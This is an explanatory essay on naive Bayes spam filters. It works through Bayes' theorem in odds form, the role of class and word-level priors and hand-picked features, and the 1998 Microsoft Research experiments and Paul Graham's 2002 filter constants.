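# Subjective priors and measurable results in naive Bayes spam filters

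## How a naive Bayes spam filter combines beliefs with evidence

A spam filter decides whether an incoming e-mail is spam (unsolicited bulk mail) or ham (all other mail). To train a naive Bayes filter, someone first sorts old messages into spam and ham, and the program counts how often each word occurs in each group. When a new message arrives, the filter uses Bayes' theorem to combine the counts for the words in that message into an estimated probability of spam. If that probability is above a chosen threshold, the filter treats the message as spam.

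Applying Bayes' theorem here requires a prior as well as counts. A prior is a probability that someone assigns before considering the evidence at hand, and the people who build a filter make several other choices that the counts don't determine. Statisticians and philosophers have long disputed whether personal judgement may play such a part in reasoning from data. Spam filters are an unusually concrete case because many of the judgements are written in the program as numbers, and anyone with sorted mail can check how well the filter works.

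E-mail programs began using naive Bayes in the 1990s. Jason Rennie's ifile, which dates from 1996, used it to sort mail into folders. Rennie explains in the program's manual, *IFILE(1)*, that ifile treats a message as an unordered collection of words and looks for the folder whose words match best. Spam was a folder like any other, listed beside "friends" and "ifile" in the example on the program's home page, *I file with ifile*. Two papers at a 1998 workshop on text categorisation then applied the method specifically to spam. Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented a program called SpamCop, and Sahami, Dumais and colleagues presented a filter from Stanford and Microsoft Research in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. Paul Graham (2003), a programmer whose own filter did much to popularise the approach, writes in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that these were apparently the first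 papers on the subject.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The calculation is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 80% equals odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 50% equals odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, so odds of 4 to 1 convert back to 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

Let x stand for the features of a message, meaning the properties that the filter looks at, most often the presence of particular words. Bayes' theorem then reads, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

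P(spam | x) = P(x | spam) × P(spam) / P(x)

Here P(spam) is the class prior, the assumed share of incoming mail that is spam, before anyone has read the message. P(x | spam) is the share of spam messages that have exactly these features. P(x) is the share of all mail that has them. The same equation holds for ham, with the same P(x) at the bottom, so dividing the equation for spam by the equation for ham makes P(x) disappear:

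P(spam | x) / P(ham | x) = [P(spam) / P(ham)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | ham)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The posterior is the probability of spam after the filter has taken the features into account, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the features occur in spam than in ham. *Pretzel* (2016), a paper on combining encrypted e-mail with services such as spam filtering, derives the inverse of the posterior odds, which is the odds of ham, starting from the expression 1 / P(spam | x) − 1.

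### The independence assumption

The class prior is a single number, which a person can count or guess. P(x | spam) is much harder to estimate. Twenty words can be present or absent in 1,048,576 different combinations, and a filter would need to know how common each one is in spam and in ham. Sahami and colleagues used 500 features, for which the number of possible combinations has 151 digits, and their first experiment had only 1,538 messages to learn from. Nearly every new message would have a combination that had not occurred before. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, call direct estimation "practically impossible" for this reason.

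Naive Bayes avoids the difficulty by assuming that, within spam and within ham, features occur independently of one another. This independence assumption is what the word "naive" refers to. It does not say that "free" and "prize" are unrelated in mail at large; they will tend to turn up together simply because both are common in spam. It says that once you know a message to be spam, finding "free" in it tells you nothing further about whether it contains "prize". If that holds, the probability of the whole combination is the product of the probabilities of the separate words, and the theorem becomes:

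posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × ratio for word 3 × …

Five hundred features now call for five hundred likelihood ratios, and a few hundred sorted messages are enough to make a start on each.

The assumption that words occur independently is false for language. The tutorial *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014) uses the message "Hello World" as an example. People who write "hello" are rather likely to write "world" next, yet the filter multiplies the two probabilities as if the words were independent. When words tend to occur together, the filter counts much the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. Still, both the tutorial and Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that the method tends to classify well even where the assumption fails. One reason is that the computed odds can be inaccurate and still fall on the correct side of the threshold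 for marking a message as spam. If the true odds that a message is spam are 20 to 1 and the filter computes 5,000 to 1, the message goes to the junk folder either way, unless the threshold lies between the two.

A naive Bayes filter assumes that features are independent of one another once you know whether a message is spam, even though nobody believes this. Methods that allow some dependence between features already existed in 1998. Sahami and colleagues mention them but keep to the naive version, and note that discarding uninformative features also reduces the harm from the assumption.

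### A message worked by hand

Suppose someone has sorted 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and a new message reads "Free prize draw Monday". The counts below are invented for the example.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Ham messages with the word | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 200 | 40 | 5 | +1.609 |
| prize | 60 | 5 | 12 | +2.485 |
| draw | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
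| Monday | 30 | 120 | 0.25 | −1.386 |

"Free" and "prize" are evidence for spam and "Monday" is evidence for ham, while "draw" is equally common in both and doesn't change the odds. The four ratios multiply to 5 × 12 × 1 × 0.25 = 15. With a class prior of 50%, the prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds are 15 to 1, which is a probability of 15 / 16, or about 94%. With a class prior of 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, so the posterior odds fall to 3.75 to 1 and the probability to about 79%. With the same word counts, a filter with a 90% threshold would therefore send the message to the junk folder under the 50% prior and to the inbox under the 20% prior.

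Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define the weight of evidence of a feature as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and write the log-odds of the class as the prior log-odds plus the sum of the weights. For the message above:

- class prior of 50%: 0 + 1.609 + 2.485 + 0 − 1.386 = 2.708
- class prior of 20%: −1.386 + 1.609 + 2.485 + 0 − 1.386 = 1.322

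The 90% threshold becomes 2.197 on this scale, and the filter checks whether the sum reaches it. The class prior is one more weight in that sum, so lowering it from 50% to 20% has exactly the same effect as adding a second word as typical of ham as "Monday".

Some filters also treat a missing word as evidence. Sahami et al. and Androutsopoulos et al. both record every feature as present or absent, and an absence has its own likelihood ratio. In the invented mail, 80% of spam and 96% of ham lack the word "free", so its absence has a ratio of 0.83 and a weight of −0.182, which is weak evidence of ham. The example leaves out absences to keep the sum short.

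With a threshold of 90%, the filter classifies this message as spam if the class prior is above 37.5%. With a threshold of 50%, any class prior above 6.25% is enough. Chan and Darwiche ask how far the prior can move before a classifier changes its verdict on any possible case. Their example is a set of three pregnancy tests with a prior of 87% and a threshold of 90%, which is 2.197 in log-odds. Among the eight possible sets of results, the weakest that counts as positive has log-odds of 3.327 and the strongest that counts as negative has 0.619. Any prior from 68.4% up to just under 97% therefore gives the same eight verdicts, so two doctors could hold quite different opinions about the patient and still agree on every result. A spam filter with hundreds of features has no such wide gap around its threshold, because some of the many conceivable messages will lie very near it. In practice,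 the prior's effect depends on how many of the messages that actually arrive are that close.

### Where judgement enters

A naive Bayes filter depends on judgement in six places: the choice of features, the class prior, the word-level prior, the independence assumption, the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives, and the labels.

A filter's designers choose which features it looks at, and they base much of that choice on domain knowledge, meaning what people who know e-mail and spam believe about them before any counting. Sahami and colleagues included the type of the sender's domain as a feature, reasoning that junk mail almost never came from university addresses. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used only single words because they wanted to study a filter that needed no manual preparation. Designers also choose what counts as a word. Graham's first filter ignored capitals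 and exclamation marks and gave every form of "free" the same spam probability, 0.76. When he treated the forms separately, the probabilities ranged from 0.65 for a plain "free" in the body of a message to 0.9999 for "FREE" in the subject line.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues estimate the class prior from the share of spam in their training mail, but that share depends on how someone assembled the mail. In one collection that Sahami and colleagues used, 1,578 of 1,789 messages were junk, and the owners had already deleted many of their legitimate messages. One of their users received 222 messages in an ordinary week, of which 45 were junk. Spambase, a collection from Hewlett-Packard Labs, contains 1,813 spam messages among 4,601, according to the data repository OpenML. The table below uses the share of spam from each of these collections and two others as the class prior for "Free prize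 draw Monday", leaving the word counts unchanged.

| Source of the class prior | Share of spam | Resulting probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate network, 1997 study, cited by Androutsopoulos and colleagues | 10% | 62.5% |
| Test collection of Androutsopoulos and colleagues | 16.6% | 74.9% |
| One user's week, Sahami and colleagues | 20.3% | 79.2% |
| Spambase, OpenML | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| Stored mail, Sahami and colleagues | 88.2% | 99.1% |

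The shares in the table are all correct counts, but the table doesn't show which one suits a particular mailbox. Graham assumed 50% because the proportion of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that it seemed to him worthless as a predictor. At 50%, the prior odds equal 1 and drop out of the formula. This is still an assumption, although Graham describes it as knowing nothing about the prior. In a mailbox where one message in five is spam, it overstates the odds of spam fourfold. Graham thought that a filter would probably do better with the real figure if a mailbox's share of spam was consistently very high or very low.

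The word-level prior is the spam probability a filter assumes for a word when it has little or no data about that word. The sample word list on ifile's page shows why a filter needs one. The list comes from three messages per folder, and in it the word "mindspring" (the name of an internet provider) occurs seven times in the "ifile" folder, five times in mail from friends and never in spam. Taken literally, these counts give the word a probability of zero in spam. Because the filter multiplies probabilities, no message containing "mindspring" could ever be classified as spam, whatever the rest of it said. Three messages per folder are too few to justify that, so the filter needs an assumption until more mail arrives. The open-source filter SpamBayes has an explicit formula for it.

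The independence assumption is a judgement about what the filter can ignore. It is false of language, but the designer accepts it because the resulting model can be trained on a small amount of mail.

A false positive is a ham message that the filter classifies as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it classifies as ham. Most people mind losing a legitimate email far more than having to delete an advertisement. The cost ratio, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues write as λ, is the number of false negatives that someone judges to be as bad as one false positive, and it determines the threshold.

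Labels are the verdicts "spam" and "ham" that people attach to the old messages, and a good deal of opinion can go into them. As Androutsopoulos and colleagues remark, a message is spam because it was mailed blindly to masses of people, whatever it says, and a reader must often guess from the text whether it was. Graham's filter caught two messages that had reached him through a mistyped address and one from somebody who took him for another person, all of which he thought were arguably neither spam nor ham. He also counted as ham two company newsletters he had never asked for, because he had not been deleting them as spam before.

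Of these six, only the class prior and the word-level prior are priors in the strict sense, because only they are probabilities that someone assigns before seeing the evidence. People often use the word much more loosely. A commenter under *Bayes' rule =/= Bayesian inference*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses it for the combined output of all the mental rules of thumb that are too weak or unreliable to reach awareness. In that sense, everything a designer brings to the job is a prior. This loose usage is a problem because the six respond to data in different ways. Enough mail will outweigh almost any word-level prior. The independence assumption fails when tested, but designers keep it anyway. No amount of mail can show that a cost ratio of 999 is mistaken, because the ratio is a measure of what someone cares about rather than a prediction.

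### Subjective and objective, and two meanings of probability

A number is subjective if it depends on whom one asks, and objective if anyone who follows the same procedure on the same labelled mail gets the same number. A class prior of 20% is subjective when it is somebody's hunch and objective when it comes from a count. The likelihood ratios in the worked example are objective. Once someone has fixed the prior, the features and the other design choices, the final score is objective too, and so is the error rate on held-out mail, which is labelled mail that the designer uses only for testing.

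A number can be objective in this sense and still be incorrect, or valid only for some people. The 88.2% share in the table is objective but would be a poor forecast for most inboxes. In Spambase, the word "george" is a sign of ham because the ham came from the collectors' own files, and one of them was George Forman. Anyone who repeats the count will get the same result, but the word would be a sign of ham in hardly anyone else's mail. An objective number also usually depends on a choice of procedure, which may be as personal as any hunch.

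People disagree about priors because they disagree about what a probability is. Subjective Bayesians define it as a person's degree of belief. Two people can hold different degrees of belief without either being wrong, as long as each follows the rules of probability and uses Bayes' theorem to update the belief as evidence comes in. Frequentists define probability as the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions, so the probability that a message is spam is a property of the stream of mail rather than of the person reading it.

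Frequentists and Bayesians both accept Bayes' theorem. *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference* gives the example of a medical test that detects 90% of the sick, clears 80% of the healthy and looks for a disease that 1% of people have. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so a patient who tests positive has about a 4.3% chance of being ill. The post calls this answer "not Bayesian or frequentist; it's just correct". But when the rates are unknown, a frequentist estimates them from a sample and puts the estimates into the formula, whereas a Bayesian starts with a prior for each rate and revises it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues estimate all their probabilities as frequency ratios from the training mail, so their filter, despite its name, uses no Bayesian statistics in this sense.

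The two procedures give nearly the same result with thousands of observations, but their results can differ when there are only a few. The same post shows this with an ordinary-looking coin whose owner says it will land heads 90% of the time. Five tosses give four heads. The frequentist's 95% interval for the rate of heads runs from 0.38 to 0.99, so the frequentist cannot rule out the owner's claim. The Bayesian has seen many coins and starts with a prior equivalent to about sixty earlier tosses, half of them heads. The corresponding interval runs from 0.40 to 0.64, and the Bayesian still finds the claim very hard to believe. Someone less confident that ordinary-looking coins are fair would have started with a different prior and got a third result from the same five tosses. A spam filter's estimate for a word it has seen only a few times depends on the prior in the same way.

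## Microsoft Research, 1998: hand-picked features put to the test

The choice of features is one of the easiest judgements in a spam filter to check. A designer can train the filter on the same mail with and without a set of features, then compare the errors on held-out mail. Sahami and colleagues made this comparison in their 1998 paper, using features they had partly thought up themselves.

One of the four, David Heckerman, had studied medicine and helped found a company whose programs diagnosed diseases from pathologists' knowledge of symptoms. According to a profile by Microsoft (1999), he received his first junk e-mail in December 1996 and a month later was getting five a day. In the profile, he compares the filter to a physician making a diagnosis, with a message's words, sender and sending time as the clues.

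### What people suggested

The simplest version of the filter used only the words in the subject line and body. The team then added about 35 phrases, including "FREE!", "be over 21" and "only $" (as in "only $4.95"). Many came from an existing set of hand-written filtering rules, which the naive Bayes filter easily outperformed.

The team also added about 20 features that did not depend on particular words or phrases. Most of them came out of one short brainstorming meeting. The paper gives these examples:

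| Property of the message | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| Type of the sender's domain | Junk almost never comes from .edu addresses |
| Time of arrival | Most junk goes out at night |
| Attachments | Most junk has none |
| Sender's address replaced by a name | Mail programs do this for familiar senders, so the message is probably not junk |
| Sent to the user personally or through a mailing list | The difference helps to identify junk |
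| Share of subject-line characters that are neither letters nor digits | Junk has subjects such as "$$$$ BIG MONEY $$$$" |

None of these would work well as a rule on its own. Sahami and colleagues plot the share of unusual characters in the subject lines of junk and legitimate mail. The two curves clearly differ, but they overlap enough that a rule blocking every message above, say, 5% would make many mistakes. A naive Bayes filter can still use this share as one piece of evidence among hundreds.

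### How the training mail chose among the suggestions

The team discarded words that appeared fewer than three times. It then ranked the remaining candidates by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature helps tell the classes apart, and kept the top 500. The same ranking included single words, phrases and the ideas from the meeting.

For a feature X and a class C, the formula is:

MI(X; C) = sum of P(x, c) × log [ P(x, c) / (P(x) × P(c)) ]

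The sum has four terms because the feature can be present or absent and the message can be spam or ham. P(x, c) is the share of all training messages with a given combination. P(x) × P(c) is the share expected if the feature were unrelated to the class. When the two shares are equal, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Mutual information* notes that the total is therefore zero for a word that is as common in the class as in the whole collection. The total is highest for a word that occurs in every document of the class and in no others.

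The invented counts for "Free prize draw Monday" show how the ranking works. Of the 2,000 messages, 10% are spam containing "free" and 2% are ham containing it, compared with the 6% each expected by chance. Spam without the word makes up 40% and ham without it 48%, compared with an expected 44% each. With base-2 logarithms, the four terms are 0.074 − 0.032 − 0.055 + 0.060 = 0.047 bits. The highest possible score is 1 bit, because the mail is evenly divided between spam and ham.

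| Word | Likelihood ratio | Messages with the word | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 5 | 240 | 0.047 |
| Monday | 0.25 | 150 | 0.022 |
| prize | 12 | 65 | 0.020 |
| draw | 1 | 16 | 0 |

"Prize" is much stronger evidence of spam than "free" when it occurs, but it occurs in far fewer messages and so ranks lower. "Monday" ranks slightly above "prize" even though it is evidence of ham. "Draw" would be the first word dropped. A feature suggested at the brainstorming meeting would also be dropped if it turned out to be equally common in spam and ham.

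Discarding weak features can also make a filter more accurate. Stanford NLP's *Feature selection* gives the example of a rare word, "arachnocentric", that happens to occur only in training documents about China. A classifier may then assign any new document containing the word to China. In the textbook's test on news articles, reducing the vocabulary from 132,776 terms to a small selection raised a combined score for precision and recall by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain was for the version of naive Bayes that records only whether a word is present, which Sahami and colleagues also used. Selection by mutual information can still favor a word because of a coincidence in the training mail, although the minimum of three occurrences removes the rarest words.

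The choice of 500 was also a judgement. Sahami and colleagues write that they did not search rigorously for the best number and kept 500 because it gave reliable results in early trials. They do not report how many of the 55 or so hand-picked features made the final list.

### Domain knowledge without a prior

The people at the meeting chose which properties the filter should look for, and the training mail determined how much each one counted. Somebody believed that junk goes out at night, but nobody gave the filter a number for that belief. The program calculated the likelihood ratio from the training mail, so if ham in that mail had been more likely than junk to be sent at night, a night-time message would have counted as evidence of ham. The paper doesn't specify which value of the mailing-list feature points to junk, and the method works without anyone specifying it.

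Unlike a word-level prior, a hand-picked feature does not specify a probability. But the choice of features is harder to correct with data in one respect, because leaving a property out has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, and more mail will not change that ratio until someone adds the feature.

Designers can reduce this problem by letting the program consider many more candidates than people could list themselves. Microsoft (2003) reports that its later SmartScreen filter, which it traces back to work that Heckerman led in 1997, looked for more than 500,000 characteristics, based on messages that users had labelled.

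### Results on 251 later messages

Sahami and colleagues trained the filter on the 1,538 oldest of their 1,789 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived later, which resembles real use. They classified a message as junk only if its computed probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%, which amounts to treating one blocked legitimate message as being as bad as 999 missed junk messages.

The paper reports precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really were spam, and recall, the share of all spam that the filter caught. It gives the same two percentages for ham. A test set of 175 spam and 76 ham messages reproduces all twelve published figures, so the numbers of errors can be worked out:

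| Features offered to the filter | Spam precision | Spam recall | Spam missed, of 175 | Ham blocked, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.1% | 94.3% | 10 | 5 |
| Words and phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% | 10 | 4 |
| Words, phrases and non-textual features | 100% | 98.3% | 3 | 0 |

Adding the 35 phrases led the filter to misclassify one fewer ham message but catch no additional spam. Adding the 20 or so non-textual features, which had taken very little work, cut the total number of errors from 14 to 3. Sahami and colleagues conclude that even a little domain knowledge greatly improves the filter. The fullest set of features also did consistently better when they varied the threshold.

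The filter achieved this even though, by the same arithmetic, spam made up 91% of the training messages but only 70% of the later test messages. A class prior counted from the training mail would therefore have overstated the odds of spam by a factor of about four and a half, which makes a filter more likely to block ham.

The 100% precision was measured on only 76 ham messages, which is too few to rule out mistakes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. For 76 ham messages, that limit is 3/76, or about 4%. A filter that blocked 4% of ham in the long run would still get through 76 ham messages without blocking any about one time in twenty.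 With 4% blocked, someone who receives 177 ham messages a week would lose about seven of them.

A Bayesian's limit would depend on the prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a drug used in X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. A prior based on an older drug's known risk of 0.15% gives a limit of only 0.11%. Even priors meant to express no opinion give different limits. For the 76 ham messages, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives a limit of 3.8%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "noninformative" prior, gives about 2.5%.

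There is somewhat better evidence that the extra features helped, because all three versions of the filter classified the same messages. The fullest version let through all five ham messages that the words-only version had blocked, and it blocked no other ham. If the extra features made no difference, the chance that all five changes would be improvements is 1 in 32. The fullest version also caught a net seven more spam messages. But the test used only one split of one collection into training and test messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues later divided their own mail into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, which they note makes results less prone to random variation.

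### A plausible idea that failed

Sahami and colleagues also noticed that junk mail fell mainly into two groups, advertisements for pornographic websites and get-rich-quick offers. The two share little vocabulary, so giving each its own class seemed reasonable. Of 1,183 messages, the team used 916 for training and 267 for testing. One filter sorted messages into legitimate mail and junk. Another sorted them into legitimate mail, pornographic junk and other junk, and the team counted a junk message as correctly classified if it landed in either junk class.

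| Classes | Spam precision | Spam recall | Spam missed, of 191 | Ham blocked, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham and junk | 98.9% | 94.2% | 11 | 2 |
| Ham, pornographic junk and other junk | 95.5% | 77.0% | 44 | 7 |

Dividing the junk made the filter miss more spam and also block more legitimate mail, so it had not simply become more cautious about blocking.

"A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail" gives two explanations for why the three-class filter made more mistakes than the two-class one. The first is that a feature that separates junk from legitimate mail may be equally common in both kinds of junk, which makes it less useful for a three-way choice. The second, which the paper considers more convincing, is that the three-class filter had too little data. With 500 features, two classes require 1,000 feature probabilities and three require 1,500, and the two junk classes had to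 share 781 training messages. Estimates from fewer messages vary more by chance, which leads to more mistakes. The paper has no experiment to separate the two explanations. Repeating the comparison with much more mail could help, since a shortage of data should then matter less.

The designers may well have been right that junk came in two main kinds, but building that belief into the filter made it worse. Ranking features by mutual information couldn't have prevented this, because it removes weak features but doesn't change the classes the designers defined. The team found the mistake only because they tested both versions on held-out mail.

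The experiment also shows that the earlier result of zero blocked ham messages is weak evidence. The two-class filter used the same three kinds of features as the best filter in the first experiment, but it blocked two of 76 ham messages. Both collections contained 211 ham messages, 76 of them in the test set, so the ham was very probably the same. The main difference was that the two-class filter had learned from fewer junk messages.

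### A week of real mail

These collections were missing much of the legitimate mail that people read once and delete. A working filter has to handle that mail too, so Sahami and colleagues ran a further test on one user's complete incoming mail. They trained the filter on 2,593 messages from the previous year and tested it on all 222 that arrived the following week, again with the full set of features and the 99.9% threshold.

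| | Classified as junk | Classified as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Junk, according to the user | 36 | 9 |
| Legitimate, according to the user | 3 | 174 |

Recall was 80%, well below the 98.3% of the first experiment, and precision was 92.3%. The filter blocked 1.7% of the legitimate mail.

The authors then read the three false positives. One was a junk message forwarded to the user, with "Check out this spam..." at the top and the full text below. The other two were stories about "hype" in the web search industry from a news service the user subscribed to, which they describe as not very important to the user. They conclude that blocking all three would have lost no significant information and that such a filter would be practical for commercial use.

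The count of three blocked legitimate messages is a measurement, given the user's labels, but the claim that they did not matter is an opinion, and the case for the filter depends heavily on it. The 99.9% threshold implies that blocking three legitimate messages is as bad as letting through 2,997 pieces of junk, and the filter caught only 36 that week. If blocking those three messages did no harm, however, the filter had only benefits.

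The authors' reading has some merit. Almost all the text of the forwarded message was spam, and a filter that works mainly from words can hardly be expected to detect why the user wanted it. The label "legitimate" was the user's opinion, and the harm from losing a message does depend on its contents.

The authors made this judgement after seeing the errors and reported it only for errors that counted against the filter, so it could only improve the score. Moving the forwarded message to the junk column raises precision from 92.3% to 94.9%, and excusing the news stories as well raises it to 100%. The user could instead have rated the importance of every legitimate message before the filter ran. The ratings would still have been opinions, but nobody could afterwards have adjusted the count of important messages blocked.

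Three messages are also very few to generalise from. Even if 63% of the ham the filter blocked in the long run were important, there would be a 5% chance that three blocked messages were all unimportant.

The sender and recipient of a message may disagree about its importance. In late 1998 the greeting-card company Blue Mountain Arts sued Microsoft because a filter in a test version of Outlook Express was putting its cards in the junk folder, as Samson recounts in *Hartford House, Ltd. v. Microsoft Corporation, et al*. Neither side's account identifies this as the filter from the paper. Microsoft (1998) agreed that the cards went to the junk folder but disputed how much harm this did, replying that the filter was off unless users switched it on, that it treated Microsoft's own cards the same way, and that users could still read the cards in the junk folder. A California court ordered Microsoft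 to explain to Blue Mountain how its cards could reach the inbox, and to warn users that the filter might misplace legitimate mail.

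## Paul Graham's filter, 2002: constants set by judgement

Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognise spam before he tried counting words. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, reports that word counts immediately did better and revealed clues he had missed. For example, "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

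Sahami and colleagues had people suggest some of the features and used the training mail to weight them. Graham used word counts to choose the features as well, and his program looks at nearly every word in a message, including the headers and the HTML code. He used his own judgement to set a handful of numbers in the formula. He gives a reason for most of them, often that he tried several values and the one he chose worked.

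### From counts to a score

Graham started with about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ham messages. The program counts how often each word occurs in each collection. If a word occurs b times in the spam and g times in the ham, its spam probability p is:

p = (b / number of spam messages) / (b / number of spam messages + 2g / number of ham messages)

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

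score = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

This is equivalent to converting each p to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplying the fifteen results. The filter marks a message as spam if its score is above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1.

The table lists the constants with Graham's reasons. His reason for using fifteen words comes from *Plan for Spam FAQ*, and the others come from the original essay.

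| Constant | Value | Graham's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of ham counts | 2 | Reduces false positives; chosen by trial and error |
| Occurrences needed before a word gets its own probability | 5, counting each ham occurrence twice | None given |
| Limits on a word's probability | 0.01 and 0.99 | Trial and error |
| Probability for an unknown word | 0.4 | Trial and error; spam words tend to be familiar, so a new word is probably fairly innocent |
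| Words used per message | 15 | Nearly all spam has about that many incriminating words; using more adds neutral ones, and using only five blocks ham that contains two or three bad ones |
| Threshold | 0.9 | Makes little difference, because few scores fall in the middle |

The formula has a further bias because Graham counts every occurrence of a word but divides by the number of messages, not by their total length. He says this also protects slightly against false positives, but it does so only if ham messages are longer on average than spam.

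The 0.4 for unknown words is a word-level prior, and the program stops using it abruptly. A word that has occurred four times in spam and never in ham still counts as unknown, so it is weak evidence of ham. At the fifth occurrence its probability jumps to 0.99, which multiplies its odds by about 150. Further occurrences in spam don't change the probability. In January 2003, Graham gave the example of two words that had never occurred in his ham, one with 3 occurrences in spam and the other with 1,223. He had evidently lowered the minimum of five by then. The old rule would have given both words a probability of 0.99, which didn't feel right to him. He changed the figure to 0.9999 for words with more than ten occurrences and 0.9998 for the rest, on the grounds that his collections had grown to about 10,000 messages each.

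The threshold is easier to compare with Graham's stated views. He writes that for most users, missing a legitimate message is "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam, and a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to treating it as 9 times worse. But in the same paragraph he compares a filter that blocks legitimate mail to an acne cure that carries a risk of death, which suggests a much higher ratio.

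### A spam message that only just failed to get through

In typical spam, Graham found fifteen or more words with a spam probability of 0.99, which makes the calculation trivial. He therefore also gives an unusual spam message in which some words have high spam probabilities and others have low ones. The odds below follow from his probabilities.

| Word | Spam probability | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
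| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 each | 99 each |
| enter | 0.908 | 9.81 |
| quality | 0.892 | 8.27 |
| investment | 0.857 | 5.98 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.67 |
| very | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| organization | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| supported, people's | 0.090 each | 0.099 each |
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| standardization | 0.073 | 0.079 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.047 each | 0.050 each |

Multiplying the odds for the seven words that indicate spam gives about 2.2 billion to 1 for spam. The eight that indicate ham give about 237 million to 1 for ham. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves odds of about 9.3 to 1 for spam, which is Graham's score of 0.9027 and barely above the threshold. One of the seven spam words, "enter", was a mistake. Graham explains that it had a high probability because it occurs in instructions for unsubscribing, but this message used it innocently. Without "enter",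 the odds would be about even.

Graham's formula assumes a class prior of 50%. A prior of 20% would lower the odds from 9.3 to about 2.3, giving a score of 0.70, and the message would reach the inbox. Any prior below about 49% would have the same result.

Doubling the ham counts has a far larger effect. It halves the odds for every word whose probability isn't at one of the limits, which is the case for twelve of these fifteen words. Without the doubling, the same fifteen words would give odds 2¹² (4,096) times higher, or about 38,000 to 1. (This assumes that no word is common enough to reach the program's cap on word rates, which is one occurrence per message.) Graham describes the doubling as a way to bias the probabilities "slightly", which is fair for one word, but for this message it has the same effect as a class prior of one spam in about 4,100 messages.

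The doubling can also keep ham from being classified as spam. In *RE*, a message to the mailing list for developers of the Python programming language, Tim Peters describes a short, innocent note about the speed of computer programs that a filter based on Graham's scored at 0.9992 without the doubling. None of the sixteen words the filter used was strong evidence, but many, including "all", "these" and "our", were somewhat more common in spam. Halving the odds for all sixteen would lower the score to about 0.02. Peters suggests that this may be the doubling's main effect, since it moves common words like "these" close to 0.5, where the filter ignores them.

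In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett interprets the doubling as a judgement that a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative. Weighting the errors that way would double the odds needed to call a message spam, whatever the message contained. Graham's doubling doesn't correspond to any single weighting, because it can change the odds by a factor of anywhere from 1, when all fifteen words are at 0.99, to 32,768, when none is at a limit.

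### The combining formula assumes that half of all mail is spam

A few days after Graham's essay appeared, Peters was already working on a Python filter based on it. He warned another programmer that Graham had "pulled his formulas out of thin air", and Peters (2002), in *[Python-Dev] Re*, showed what the combining formula leaves out. Take two words, X and Y. Bayes' theorem and the independence assumption give:

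P(spam | X, Y) = P(spam) P(X | spam) P(Y | spam) / [P(spam) P(X | spam) P(Y | spam) + P(ham) P(X | ham) P(Y | ham)]

Graham's program doesn't store P(X | spam), the share of spam that contains the word. It stores the probability in the other direction, P(spam | X). Bayes' theorem converts one to the other:

P(X | spam) = P(spam | X) P(X) / P(spam)

Substituting this for each word, and the corresponding expression for ham, makes P(X) and P(Y) cancel. The result is A / (A + B), where:

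- A = P(spam | X) P(spam | Y) / P(spam)
- B = P(ham | X) P(ham | Y) / P(ham)

Graham multiplies the same probabilities but does not divide by P(spam) and P(ham). This makes no difference if the two are equal, that is, if half of all mail is spam. Peters writes that the formula otherwise distorts the naive Bayes result.

Graham's example for explaining the formula shows how large the distortion can be. In the example, 60% of people taller than seven feet play basketball, as do 72% of people carrying a ball. *Probability* combines these figures into a 79.4% chance that someone with both traits plays. That is correct if half of all people play basketball. If only one person in 1,000 does, each clue is very strong evidence, because it raises the odds from 1:999 to better than even. Together, the two clues then give odds of about 3,850 to 1.

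The filter avoids most of this problem because it divides each word's count by the number of messages in that collection, so p is already the probability that would apply if spam and ham were equally common. The combining formula makes the same assumption, so the result lacks only one factor for the real class prior. A 20% prior therefore divides the odds by four only once. If the program had instead stored the true share of spam among messages containing each word in a mailbox that was 20% spam, combining fifteen of these values would understate the odds by a factor of 4¹⁴, or about 268 million.

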